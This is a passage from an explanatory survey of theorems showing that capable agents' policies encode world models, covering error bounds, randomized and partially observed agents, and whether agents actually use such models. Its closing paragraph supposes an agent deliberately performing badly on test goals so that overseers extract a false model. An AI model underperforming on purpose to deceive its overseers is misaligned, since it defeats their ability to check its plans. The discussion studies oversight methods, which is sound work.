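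"General Agents Contain World Models" compares its result with the 2024 theorem in "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" and concludes that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If rain and wet pavement always appear together, an agent can predict and plan for both without knowing which causes the other. But it needs to know this to cope with a change such as someone hosing down the pavement.

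In the experiments, agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. For the agents with the most experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals limited to a depth setting of 10, and 0.031 with a setting of 200 or more. For the agents with the least experience, the average error stayed above 0.15. However, all of these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their experience, so the experiment confirms that the procedure can find an existing model, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

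*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) offers more direct evidence on that question by recovering environment dynamics from the Q-values (estimates of how well each action serves a goal) of agents trained without an explicit model. The method worked in several environments, even with sets of goals that fell well short of what the theory requires, but it needs access to the Q-values as well as the agent's behaviour.

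The theorem of Richens and colleagues has these idealizations:

- The agent never chooses at random.
- It always sees the complete state of the environment.
- It performs close to the best possible level on every goal of the required kind. With ten pushes, the two branches together list 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of success and failure. With a thousand pushes, the number of patterns has 302 digits.
- The environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible events, including a permanent shutdown.

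### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the first two idealizations and weakens the third.

An agent that may randomize doesn't have to commit itself to one branch, so its first action is less informative. Cifuentes looks instead at which first action it takes with the higher probability. If one branch has a chance of 1/2 + ε, the agent must favour that branch whenever

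ε > δ / (2(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.125, so a randomizing robot must favour any branch with a chance above 62.5 percent. At *k* = 7, the better branch's chance is only 62 percent, so the robot may favour either branch and switch at 7 or 8. A deterministic robot with the same δ must switch at 7.

The proof now requires δ to be below 1/2. A robot that chooses its first action by tossing a coin, and then does what that branch requires, gets at least half of the best possible chance on every goal of this type. It therefore satisfies the condition for δ = 1/2 without knowing anything about the door. For smaller δ, the error after *N* attempts is at most

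√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L*/*N*) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*, where *L* = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

It still shrinks like 1/√*N*, but *L* grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2. These are the bounds for the door with a thousand attempts:

| δ | Deterministic agent | Agent that may randomize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 0.45 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.046 | none |

Cifuentes then lets the agent observe the state only through a noisy or incomplete signal. The original proof relied on a policy that finds its way back to the door after each push, which may be impossible for a robot that can't tell where it is. Suppose two corridors look identical, and the way out is to turn left in one and right in the other. A robot that always turns the same way never gets out, but one that turns at random eventually does. The new proof therefore uses a policy that moves entirely at random after its first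 action. In a finite environment where every state is reachable, a robot following this policy keeps returning to the door and pushing it. The goals have no time limit, so it succeeds exactly as often as a robot that sees the full state.

The bound for randomizing agents therefore holds unchanged when information is hidden from the agent, even if every state looks the same to it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, Garber and colleagues showed that hidden information changes the conclusion.

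Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and explains that the goals are defined in terms of the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. To choose well, the agent needs to know how often the door opens, but not its own location. The procedure recovers the transition probabilities between the true states, provided that whoever asks can describe those states, but it recovers nothing about how the agent's observations depend on them.

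If the goals referred only to observations, the result would not hold in general. When every state produces the same observation, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could infer those probabilities from the policy. Cifuentes leaves open what can be recovered in less extreme cases, and warns that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

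His third result needs only goals with two sequences, such as "the door sticks *r* times in a row" and "the door opens ten times in a row". The first has a probability of 0.3^*r*, and the second has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, which is about 0.028. An optimal deterministic robot prefers the first when *r* = 2, because its probability is 0.09, and the second when *r* = 3, because the probability of the first drops to 0.027. From these two choices we can calculate that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.70 and 0.76. Richens and colleagues had already used goals like these in their experiments.

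With this method, the error shrinks like (log *N*)/*N* if δ is below 1/2, even for agents that aren't optimal. When *N* goes from 100 to 10,000, 1/√*N* falls by a factor of 10 and (log *N*)/*N* by a factor of 50. For an optimal agent, the original procedure's error was already slightly smaller, at 1/*N*, so the only gain is simpler goals. The proof covers deterministic agents that see the full state, so Cifuentes hasn't removed all three idealizations at once.

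Each of these theorems still requires good performance on every goal in the test. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only good average performance over a set of diagnostic goals, and also allows randomized policies. These weaker assumptions better describe the agents in the 2025 experiments, which did well overall but failed at some goals. Without further assumptions, the result doesn't extend to counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

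### A model that the agent may not use

A robot could satisfy all the conditions with an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. We could extract the door's probability from the table, even though the robot never calculates a probability or imagines pushing a door. One can therefore object that a model we can extract from an agent's behaviour may not be one the agent uses.

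Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their procedure is meant to recover the environment's true dynamics. If we assume instead that the agent has a model and acts nearly optimally according to it, the procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong. But that version assumes the agent has a model, so the theorem can't be used to argue that the agent has one.

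*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the 2024 and 2025 theorems both treat the agent as a mapping from a known task or environment to a policy, and extract the model by querying this mapping many times. The model is a property of everything the agent would do across those queries, so a robot that only ever performs one task might reveal very little of it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, go further and make the model depend partly on the observer. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same regulator, and the model may be trivial, as it would be for the roof. The result of Richens and colleagues leaves the observer less freedom,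 because although someone has to supply the list of states and the goals, the procedure then returns estimates guaranteed to be close to the true probabilities.

Part of this disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers still use the term for very different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

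Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to check whether plans are safe, especially where the agents understand the environment better than their overseers do. This only requires the extracted model to be accurate, whether or not the agent uses it. Its accuracy depends on the agent pursuing every goal in the test almost as well as possible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent doesn't meet this standard, a different model of the environment can explain the same policy, so the policy alone doesn't identify the true one. An agent that deliberately chose badly on some of the test goals could therefore give its overseers a false model, and they would need their own knowledge of the environment to notice.
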